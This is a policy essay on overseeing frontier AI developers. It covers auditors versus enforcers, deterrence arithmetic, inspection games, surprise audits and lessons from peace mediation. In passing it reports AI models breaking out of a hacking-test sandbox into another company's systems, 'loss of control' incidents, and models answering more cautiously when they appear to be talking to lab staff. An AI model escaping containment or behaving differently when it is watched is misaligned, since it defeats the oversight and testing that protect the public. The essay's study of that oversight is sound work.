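# Combining enforcement and neutral auditing in the oversight of frontier AI companies

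## Frontier AI developers, their auditors and their regulators

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted roughly five such companies. Each law sets its own threshold for the companies it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a performance threshold that includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best.

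An auditor is an outside body that checks a frontier AI developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard and reports what it finds. An enforcer is a public authority that can compel disclosure, fine a company, restrict it or stop it. Developers and a few auditors have most of the technical knowledge, while governments have the legal power, so any oversight scheme has to settle how auditors and enforcers work together.

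The question became urgent in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts that in July OpenAI's models broke out of the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More incidents came to light. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessment. Legislators in California and Congress began considering who should do the assessing.

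### What each party knows, wants and can do

The developer knows more about its model than its auditors or regulators do. It holds the model, the training records, the internal test results and the incident logs, and it employs the people who can interpret them. It has reasons to want a safe model, since a disaster would badly damage the company, but it also wants to ship before its rivals do. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a launch date. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer also decides which outsiders get access.

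Auditors today are mostly small research organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, alongside government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They know how to probe a model, and those that work with several developers can compare the companies' practices. Auditors want to be right, to be believed and to keep their access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An auditor can test, ask questions and write a report, which it may publish if its contract with the company allows.

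Enforcers include the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU AI Act, and state attorneys general in the United States. California sued OpenAI late in 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Enforcers want companies to obey the law and the public to be protected from harm, though elected officials also answer to voters and to industries they would like to keep. Their main weakness is limited knowledge. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's frontier AI law leaves the design of risk management to the companies because they hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify what the companies disclose.

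### An audit of a claim about weapons

Suppose a company is about to release a model and claims that the model cannot seriously help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The auditor has to find out whether the claim is true and whether the company had good grounds for it.

An auditor starts with the company's tests. These may be fixed sets of questions, longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, or red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists all of these among the biological tests that SecureBio, an outside group, ran for a developer. An auditor would ask whether the questions distinguish serious help from what a good library offers, whether the company tested the version it plans to release, and whether any bad results are missing. Outsiders can rarely tell from public documents, which, Brundage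 and colleagues note, seldom give the precise conditions of a test or show whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models act differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user was presented as an AI lab employee. A refusal given to a company's own staff is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the model would refuse the same request from others.

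The auditor next examines the safeguards, because a claim that a model "cannot" do something dangerous is ambiguous. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, with added filters that block dangerous exchanges. In the second case, the claim is only as reliable as the filters, so the auditor has to try to get past them, preferably on the exact configuration that customers will use, since a late change can invalidate an earlier result.

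The auditor also needs to know who at the company judged the evidence good enough for release, what threshold they applied, who objected and whether the launch date was already fixed. Documents can supply only part of this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all.

This last step distinguishes an audit from an evaluation. An evaluator tests a model's abilities and behaviour. An auditor may do this too, but also examines the company's claims, security and decision-making. Usage is loose, and *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses "third-party AI assessment" for all such work. The distinction matters because most outside work so far has been evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments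 up to the end of 2025 focused on models and covered governance and safety culture comparatively little. They also propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so an auditor who signed off on the weapons claim today would still be taking much of it on trust.

### Independence, neutrality and leverage

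Independence means freedom from ties of money, employment or control that could bias the auditor's judgement. Neutrality means having no stake in the findings and being seen by all sides to have none. An auditor can have one without the other. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues count among the promising early developments. Neither firm worked for the other, but each had an obvious commercial interest in how its rival fared. Conversely, an engineer employed by the developer may not care how a test turns out but still lack independence, because the company can end her contract.

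Leverage is the ability to make a party change its conduct by imposing penalties, offering benefits or being believed. Fines and government contracts that a company wants are both leverage. A critical report is also leverage if customers, insurers and the press trust its source. An auditor's only leverage of its own is being believed, and it loses that once people suspect that it is beholden to the company or has a grudge against it. An enforcer can penalize a company whether or not the company likes or trusts it.

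### Why each half fails alone

In the weapons example, suppose a law forbids the release of any model that gives serious help with such a weapon, and the company says that its model complies. A regulator with no technical access can read the company's published safety policy and try the public product, but it cannot see the model without its filters or the internal tests, so it cannot know if the company has broken the law. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that an oversight body without guaranteed access can assess only what companies choose to show it, and that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. OpenAI deserves credit for telling the EU's AI Office, among others, about the July incident, but a regulator that relies on companies to report their own problems will hear mainly from those willing to do so.

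Legal power to demand documents only partly closes this gap, because officials must know what to request and be able to understand what they receive. They may also need a lot of computing power to repeat a developer's tests. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), warned that only people with access to that computing power can do the research needed to hold the companies to account.

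An auditor may have everything the regulator lacked, including full access, and find that the filters fail and the company's claim is false. Once told, the company may fix the problem, but it may also dispute the method, promise a fix later or release the model anyway, and the auditor cannot stop it. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and earlier led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Those industries only partly support her, because lack of independence did at least some of the damage in the failures that Brundage and colleagues cite. The auditors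 of Enron and Wirecard depended on large clients, and Boeing certified too much of its own work on the 737 MAX.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly run tests to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to take OpenAI's word for the fix. AISI is a government body with great technical skill, but it could not delay the release until it had finished testing. Making the tests compulsory would not be enough to give an evaluator that power. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release, and noted that CAISI still could not block deployment and that a deadline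 would let the developer ship if the evaluation ran late.

Bogen's statement is too strong if it covers every finding. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found safety issues in pre-deployment testing, which developers then fixed without being ordered to. Companies often want to know about flaws, especially those that are cheap to fix. But they may not act voluntarily on findings that would delay a launch or lose them a market. Those findings need an enforcer, and they must be sound enough for the enforcer to act on.

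### Who should do the checking

Some want a public regulator to do the checking itself. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release, in line with the long American practice of regulating products that affect health and safety. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five developers to cover, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This approach is often compared to the regulation of medicines, for instance in Tech Policy Press, but the comparison is imperfect because drug companies conduct their own trials under rules that the Food and Drug Administration sets. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or match the pace of the companies. Other critics mainly distrust the state.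 The Cato Institute (2026) objected that a White House evaluation scheme would keep its criteria, its "trusted partners" and even the names of the participating companies secret, which would prevent outsiders from scrutinizing the evaluators. The James Madison Institute fears a bottleneck open to political capture, and cites China, where a 2022 requirement to register algorithms grew within a year into security assessments before the launch of public generative AI services.

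A second camp would have private auditors check AI developers. These auditors, which a government would license or designate, are usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs). *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest version of the idea. In it, the government sets the goals, each developer must buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, and competition among those regulators produces better methods. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would cover.) Brundage and colleagues also want private bodies to do the work under public supervision, partly for their expertise and partly to keep any single institution from controlling AI oversight. A commentary in Fortune (2026) expects insurers to follow, since they currently have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic risk. Critics worry that the auditors'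 customers would be the developers they audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the history of bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Mandatory audits are also not guaranteed to be useful. By CDT's account, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

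Developers have mostly preferred voluntary audits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes third-party assessment as a valuable complement to internal safety work "when implemented in appropriate contexts", with the right mix depending on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability and what expertise the company already has. There is a serious case for keeping audits voluntary, because the science is young and a statute could fix a poor method in place. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described the testing of more complex AI systems as "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Compulsion can also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy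 a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Yet voluntary audits let a company with something to hide avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues point out that careful developers then bear the cost of auditing while less careful ones make the same safety claims more cheaply.

Governments can combine enforcement with neutral auditing. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" and would draw on the country's AI Safety Institute for technical expertise. Under the plans, frontier companies would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not include draft legislation, a start date or a threshold for which companies it would cover.

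## How detection, honest reporting and penalties work together

How large Australia's promised penalties need to be depends partly on the auditors, because a fine deters a company less when the company is more likely to escape it.

### When complying pays

The usual starting point is an economic theory of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected benefit than other uses of the same time and resources. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it extends easily to a company deciding whether to break a safety rule. Becker used a single probability, that of conviction, and a single punishment. In AI oversight, an auditor and an enforcer both have to act before a company pays anything, so it helps to split his probability into three. A developer then complies when

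d × r × s × F ≥ G

Here G is what the developer gains from the violation, for example by launching before a rival. The chance that the audit finds the violation is d, the chance that the auditor then reports it is r, and the chance that the enforcer acts on the report is s. F is the penalty, which can include more than a fine, since Becker counted punishment at its monetary equivalent and a delayed launch also costs money.

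A hypothetical developer would gain $200 million by releasing a model that breaks a safety rule. The auditor has a 60% chance of finding the violation and always reports what it finds, and the enforcer acts on half of the reports. The developer therefore has a 30% chance of paying a penalty, which must reach about $667 million to deter it. If the auditor reports only half of what it finds, the chance of paying falls to 15% and the penalty must reach about $1,333 million. If the enforcer then acted on every report, the required penalty would fall back to about $667 million. If the auditor never reports violations, the developer has no chance of paying, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

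Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. In the formula above, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the severity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition for companies that hold personal data, but includes a second loss besides the fine. Better detection makes both losses more likely, while a higher fine increases only the fine itself, so the book advises regulators to work on detection first.

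The same book shows how the chance of detection grows with repeated audits. Suppose an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault 80% of the time when it inspects the faulty control. Its chance of finding any given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three annual audits, this rises to about 69%. The book recommends automated checks and more inspection of the riskiest controls rather than more auditors.

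The three-year figure is optimistic for frontier AI. It assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding a violation, but an auditor that repeats its method may miss the same fault every year. Some violations also have to be found quickly. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections with a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the critical time may end on the day of release, and audits over the next two years would come too late.

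### Why an auditor might stay silent

An auditor has its own reasons to report or keep quiet. Economists usually model this problem with three parties: a principal, an agent, and a supervisor who watches the agent on the principal's behalf. In AI oversight, these would be the government, the developer and the auditor. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that preceded the published model of 1986, argued that coalitions among these parties can greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the principal.

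A simple version of the auditor's choice is enough here. An auditor that has found a violation reports it honestly when

q × L ≥ W

W is the value of keeping the client, q is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor then loses. In another invented example, the client is worth $20 million to the auditor and a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed. L must then be at least $200 million for the expected loss to match the value of the client. Few small research organisations have that much to lose. If everything the auditor owns and expects to earn is worth $30 million, a court award of $300 million would deter it from staying silent no more than an award of $30 million would.

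The shortage of clients makes this worse. There are only about five frontier developers to audit. Even if one auditor had all of them as clients, each worth $20 million, it would lose only $100 million if exposure ended its business, for instance through loss of its licence. That is half of what the example requires, so the auditor would report honestly only if the chance of exposure were at least 20%.

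Governments can raise that chance with back-checks, which are second, unannounced measurements that test whether the auditor's first report was true. They can also lower W, which can fall to zero, whereas L can never exceed what the auditor has. If someone other than the developer chose and paid the auditor, as researchers tried with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditor would no longer lose the client over an unwelcome report. With W at $2 million and the same 10% chance of exposure, a loss of $20 million would be enough, and the $30 million auditor could pay it. Some of W is hard to remove, such as an employee's hope of a job at the developer.

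A developer can also bribe an auditor before the auditor has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to distinguish an agreement to misrepresent a finding from a payment made in advance so that the supervisor stops looking. The first lowers r and the second lowers d. The paper shows that the principal can ignore advance payments if supervision is likely to yield information cheaply. Audits of frontier models are expensive, so a government should probably worry about advance payments. An audit narrowed in this way is also harder to expose than a false one, because the auditor can truthfully say that it reported everything it found.

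### The price of silence rises with the penalty

A larger penalty gives the developer more reason to comply, but also more reason to pay the auditor to stay silent about what it finds. In the invented example, a report gives the developer a 50% chance of a $667 million penalty, so the developer would pay up to about $333 million to suppress the report, or slightly less because the deal might be discovered. If the penalty were $1,333 million, it would pay up to about $667 million. Both sums are far larger than the $20 million the auditor gains by keeping the client. The developer can also offer consulting work, computing time or well-paid jobs instead of cash.

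At the lower penalty, an auditor with a 10% chance of exposure would have to stand to lose about $3.5 billion to refuse the most that the developer would offer. The chance of an honest report therefore depends on the penalty. If a government learns that auditors are suppressing half of their findings and doubles the fine in response, the auditors may suppress more. Large fines still deter if something else keeps auditors honest, such as frequent back-checks or criminal liability for the people involved.

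Larger penalties can also backfire without any bribe. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents an economic model in which an authority delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor catches. A low count may mean that few people offend or that the monitor barely looks, and the authority cannot tell which. When different levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can get only the lowest of them from the monitor. Raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum effort the authority can obtain. The result reverses when the monitor has a strong personal commitment to stopping offences, and the authority can then obtain only high levels of effort. Many people at AI evaluation organisations may well have that commitment, but a regulator cannot easily verify it.

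One answer is to reward auditors for what they find. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an older proposal to pay enforcers enough to make collusion irrational. But the form of the reward matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the kind of regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark advocate. In the model, each private regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and the companies observe its choice before deciding whether to work safely.

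Using a model of an AI market, Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies destabilizes the market. A regulator with good tests deters unsafe conduct, so it catches nobody, earns nothing and has no reason to keep investing. They recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. Good pay would also give even a small auditor, which otherwise has little to lose, a valuable income to protect. But the government would still need its own technical staff to discover what auditors missed. The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, many more than the frontier AI market has, and the researchers warn that overly generous payments could slow companies down where the risks are low.

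### The inspection game

The calculations so far treat the chance of detection as fixed, but the auditor decides how hard to look, partly by guessing how the company will behave, and the company guesses how hard the auditor will look. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys its later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

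*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a simple game between two players. One chooses whether to offend, and the other chooses whether to pay for an inspection, which earns a reward if it uncovers an offence. If the inspector always inspects, the other player doesn't offend, and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the other player starts offending. Neither can settle on a fixed choice, so both have to be unpredictable.

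In equilibrium, the inspector inspects just often enough that offending brings no gain on average, a rate equal to the offender's gain divided by the penalty. If the gain is $200 million, as in the earlier example, and inspecting an offender always leads to punishment, the inspector inspects 30% of the time when the penalty is $667 million and 15% of the time when it is $1,333 million. The offender offends just often enough that inspecting brings no profit on average, a rate equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a successful one. The penalty doesn't affect the rate of offending, so in theory doubling the fine halves the number of inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged.

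People do not behave quite as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 participants in Leipzig play the game for 30 rounds, with some stealing money that others had earned in a quiz. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the higher penalty would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Inspections did fall, as predicted, but so did thefts, and the effect on theft was stronger. Rauhut and Junker attribute this departure from the theory to the limits of human strategic reasoning. A company with lawyers and long experience of its auditor may reason more like the theory's players than participants competing for a few euros do, so the experiment offers only modest reassurance that higher penalties would deter it.

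The theory implies that inspectors' rewards, by contrast, do affect violations. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. This is consistent with Bova and colleagues' warning about bounties, because a bigger reward for each catch lowers the violation rate but never to zero. If there were no violations, inspectors would have no reason to inspect. Some remaining violations may be tolerable for fare dodging, but bigger rewards are a poor way to prevent the release of dangerous models, where the acceptable number of violations is close to zero.

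Researchers have begun to apply these games to AI directly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) considers a company that has to remove people's data from a trained model, which can make the model less useful, and an auditor that decides how intensively to check. More checks find more violations but cost more. The analysis assumes that the auditor already knows the model's relevant characteristics, for instance from registries under the EU AI Act, but many auditors cannot rely on having that information today.

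Agarwal and colleagues apply the game to the models themselves. One AI system answers programming problems and another decides whether to challenge the answers. Heavier penalties for bad answers can again weaken the second system's incentive to check. They found that no fixed set of rewards kept the pair at the best outcome, so they had a program adjust the rewards during training. In tests on a small language model, this reduced hallucinated answers by up to 52%. A legislature cannot revise its fines that quickly, but it could let a regulator adjust how much auditing to pay for.

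### Why some audits should be a surprise

A company that knows when and where the auditor will look can comply only then and there. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses the case where an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods and the inspected party knows how many have been used. Suppose there are two quarters and one visit, and the company plans a single violation, from which it would lose as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with a probability of only one third, because an early visit leaves the company free to commit the violation uninspected in the second.

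The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded or how much they were worth, which is convenient because an inspector usually knows neither. Von Stengel also shows that the inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance. The other side then complies as long as any inspections remain. An auditor of AI companies could therefore announce how often it will make surprise visits but keep the dates secret, and it should never let a company work out that the year's visits are over.

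When monitoring follows a predictable schedule, polluters can cut emissions just for the days they are monitored. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors run only one day in six, on dates published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days and found that it was significantly worse when the monitors were off. Polluting activity fell briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaching the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

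The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that predictable, intermittent monitoring had led to under-reported pollution. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), the report suggested that polluters may time their peak emissions around the agency's online schedules. Paul Bergstrand, discussing the findings in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), said that fine particle pollution was on average 9% higher on off days at sites that monitor one day in three. The difference was 4% at sites that monitor daily, so deliberate timing probably does not explain the whole gap.

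An audit before a model's release cannot be a complete surprise, because the company sets the launch date and has to prepare access. The auditor can still choose without notice which safeguards to attack, which incident logs to read and which employees to interview, and can return unannounced after the launch to check that the company is still running the configuration it showed. The auditor can sensibly concentrate on the riskiest areas, but every area needs some chance of inspection, or the company will know where it can cut corners. The auditor may also need to disguise the tests, given Transluce's finding about users who appear to work at an AI lab.

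### What the model leaves out

The deterrence condition assumes that the auditor never accuses an innocent company. If a compliant developer also has a 10% chance of an adverse report, complying no longer guarantees that it avoids the fine, and the penalty in the opening example has to rise from $667 million to $800 million to deter equally well. Auditors and companies both want to avoid such mistakes. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, observes that the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, so false alarms mostly fall on the innocent. However, in Agarwal and colleagues' equations, larger penalties on auditors for false alarms lower the equilibrium rate of good behaviour, because they make auditing less attractive.

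The model also assumes that a violation is a plain fact, but competent auditors could disagree about whether an AI system gives "serious" help with a weapon. Vague standards make the enforcer less likely to act, because the company can contest the finding. They also make it easier for an auditor to favour a client, since nobody can prove that a lenient judgement was dishonest.

Reputation can strengthen or weaken oversight. A company may lose customers over a bad report even if the enforcer does nothing, which adds to the effective penalty. An auditor known for honesty also has more to lose by lying. But when companies choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency may attract business.

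The most serious omission is harm that no fine can match. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury, 2019) explains that because Becker's theory weighs the damage from crime against the cost of preventing it, the optimal amount of crime is usually above zero. For a violation that could kill thousands of people, the tolerable amount is very close to zero, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A fine of $100 billion deters a company no more than one of $10 billion if the company expects either to bankrupt it. An order stopping the release avoids this problem because it prevents the harm and also takes away the gain. In the original example, losing the $200 million gain would count toward the $667 million penalty, leaving a fine of about $467 million. To issue such an order in time, the enforcer would have to receive the auditor's report before the launch.

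## What peace mediation shows about mixing pressure and neutrality

An enforcer that wants to stop a dangerous release has to act while the auditor is still working, so the company will deal with both at once. Mediators in civil wars have long worked in such arrangements. A government that can threaten sanctions or promise aid often mediates alongside a small organisation whose only influence comes from the trust of the two sides, and political scientists have compared the outcomes of these efforts.

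### Power mediators and pure mediators

A power mediator brings threats and rewards, such as sanctions, aid or troops. A pure mediator has none of these and relies on trust and information. Isak Svensson, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, put the contrast into the title of a 2007 article, *Mediation with Muscles or Minds?*

The 1995 talks on Bosnia in Dayton, Ohio, were an example of power mediation. American negotiators kept the leaders of the warring sides at an air base for three weeks until they reached an agreement, which NATO-led troops then enforced. *Power in mediation* (Martin, 2007) describes the United States of that period as a superpower that would even bomb parties to the negotiating table. By contrast, the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation that worked for peace in Mozambique and Burundi, had no army or aid budget, so it had to rely on the trust of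 the people it dealt with.

A simple bargaining model shows how both approaches can end a war. Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, uses it to organise a survey of research on outside peace efforts. Two sides, A and B, compete for a prize worth R, such as control of a government, and fighting would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. A believes that it would win with probability p<sub>A</sub>, while B puts A's chance at p<sub>B</sub>. They cannot find a deal that both prefer to war when

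p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> > (c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>) / R

The left side is the gap between their estimates, and the right side is what they would save by not fighting, as a share of the prize.

In an invented example, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 60 from war after costs and will accept nothing less. B puts A's chance at 40%, so it will give up at most 50. A pure mediator might persuade A to lower its estimate to 60% and B to raise its estimate to 45%. A would then accept 50 and B would give up as much as 55, so they could settle. A power mediator could instead leave the original estimates unchanged and offer each side aid worth 8 for signing. A would then accept 52 and B would give up as much as 58. Threatening to punish whoever keeps fighting works similarly, because it raises the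 cost of war.

If the aid stops and neither side has changed its mind about who would win, A will again want at least 60 and B will again offer no more than 50. The settlement that the pure mediator arranged does not depend on payments, though it could still collapse if events changed either side's estimate of who would win.

Information and aid may not be enough when one side could win by attacking after the other disarms. Rohner calls this a commitment problem because neither side can credibly promise to keep the agreement. The usual remedy is for outside troops to guarantee the weaker side's security.

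### Quick agreements and lasting ones

Research on mediation is broadly consistent with this. Beardsley and colleagues (2006), as summarised by Rohner, compared mediators who only helped information flow between the sides, those who also proposed solutions, and those who used threats and rewards. Threats and rewards had the strongest association with signed agreements and with an end to the crisis, while helping information flow had the strongest association with reduced tension.

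Reid (2015) studied attempts to mediate civil wars from 1989 to 2006 and how long the resulting agreements lasted. Reid distinguished "capability leverage", which comes from material strength, from "credibility leverage", which comes from information, knowledge of the conflict and a visible commitment to the peace process. According to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*, mediators with capability leverage were more likely to get an agreement signed. Agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those reached without it, though they could take longer to negotiate.

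The Digest concludes that mediators should never threaten military action, which goes further than Reid's results. But military pressure helped produce the Dayton agreement, and Rohner counts Bosnia among the places where peacekeepers prevented a return to violence. The troops stayed after the signing, so the sides still had a reason to comply. Pressure may be dangerous mainly when it ends soon after the signing.

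Werner and Yuen (2005) also found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were more likely to be followed by renewed war. Sweden's expert group on aid (EBA, 2017) reported that coercive mediation had produced faster agreements, though some researchers thought the resulting peace was lower in quality and less durable.

Beardsley (2008) found that mediation in general may have this weakness. He studied disputes between states rather than civil wars, and accounted statistically for the fact that mediators do not enter disputes at random. Mediation made an agreement more likely in the short run but could often hinder peace in the long run. Rohner suggests that mediation helps most when the sides know little about each other, and that this advantage fades as they deal with each other directly.

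In AI oversight, the equivalent of a short-lived peace would be a developer that adds a safeguard to get a release approved and weakens it once attention has moved elsewhere. An enforcer can get the company to promise a safeguard, but whether the company keeps that promise probably depends on whether its engineers accept that the safeguard is needed and whether anyone continues to check. A regulator with a permanent staff is in a better position than a peace envoy who leaves after the signing, because the regulator can maintain the threat of a penalty.

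### Combining strength and trust

The question most relevant to AI oversight is whether power and trust work better together. In *Complementary mediation*, Menninga (2020) studied 312 mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2006. She compared material strength with two softer kinds of leverage: relationships with the warring sides and "credible staying power", a believable ability to stay involved after the signing. Efforts that combined material strength with the softer kinds were the most likely to produce a signed agreement.

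No mediator in the study had all three kinds of leverage, so combining them required a team. But each additional mediator lowered the chance of success, other things being equal. Coordination offset much of this effect. The odds of a better outcome were about 3.5 to 3.9 times as high for coordinated teams as for uncoordinated ones. Mediators may find it easier to coordinate when a conflict is already close to a settlement, which would exaggerate the benefit of coordination. However, most of the conflict characteristics that Menninga tested did not predict coordination.

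Her study measures mediators' resources, not how they used them. She judged material strength by the size of a mediating state's economy and counted international and non-governmental organisations as having none. Many threats and promises are private, so the data cannot show whether strong states applied pressure or whether being known to be able to was enough. If it was enough, an enforcer might help an auditor while saying little, because a developer may answer the auditor's questions more fully if it knows that a regulator could compel the answers.

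*Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) describes three problems that can arise when mediators do not coordinate: warring sides can shop for the mediator who suits them, mediators can send conflicting messages, and each mediator can leave the difficult work to others. In Burundi, many mediators sent different signals and undermined the peace process. In Angola, by contrast, the United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the United Nations to broker the Lusaka Protocol of 1994.

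An AI developer could exploit the same confusion. If an auditor says a model's filters are too weak for release and the regulator informally indicates that a smaller fix will do, the company will make the smaller fix, and the auditor will have less influence next time. The regulator and the auditor would need to agree in advance on which standard to apply and which of them tells the company what to change.

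Research on African civil wars suggests that African mediators should lead. Duursma (2017), in *Partnering to make peace*, analysed all mediation efforts in those wars between 1960 and 2012. African mediators were far more likely than outsiders to conclude a peace agreement, and their agreements were more likely to last, even though they often had fewer resources. Joint efforts by African and non-African mediators did best, particularly when the two coordinated and the African mediators led. Duursma recommends that outsiders support African mediators by lending them strength.

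Duursma favours legitimacy as the explanation for African mediators' greater success. Political Violence at a Glance's *African Mediators Outperform Their Non-African Counterparts* (2020) traces this legitimacy to values that African governments widely share, including respect for sovereignty, African unity and opposition to colonialism. His later article, *African Solutions to African Challenges* (2020), criticises the common view that success depends mainly on economic and military resources. African mediators also have other advantages, such as knowing the region or having to live with the consequences of failure. These are hard to separate from legitimacy, so the comparison with non-African mediators supports his explanation but does not prove it.

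If the finding carries over to AI, a trusted auditor should lead the inquiry and the enforcer should support it from the background. But while a mediator needs the two warring sides to see it as legitimate, an auditor also needs the confidence of people outside the company whom a dangerous model would harm. A developer might consider an auditor legitimate because the auditor is lenient. Duursma's results therefore support an auditor that both the companies and their critics accept, which is harder to find than one the industry likes.

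### Why a biased mediator may be believed

Trust does not always require neutrality. In a 2003 formal analysis that both Rohner and Menninga discuss, Andrew Kydd argued that a biased mediator may be more believable than a neutral one.

1. Each side in a conflict is unsure how hard the other would fight. A mediator can bring a settlement closer by telling one side that its opponent is determined and that it should make concessions.
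2. A mediator who cares only about ending the conflict wants those concessions whether or not the opponent is determined, and so has reason to give the same advice in either case.
3. The side that hears the advice understands this and learns nothing from it.
4. A mediator who favours that side would want it to hold out against a weak opponent, and would advise concessions only if the opponent really was determined.
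5. That mediator's advice to concede is therefore believable, because it goes against the mediator's own preferences.

For example, a house buyer learns little when the estate agent says that another bidder is about to offer more, because the agent wants a sale whether or not that is true. The same warning is worth taking seriously when it comes from the buyer's sister, who has no stake in the sale.

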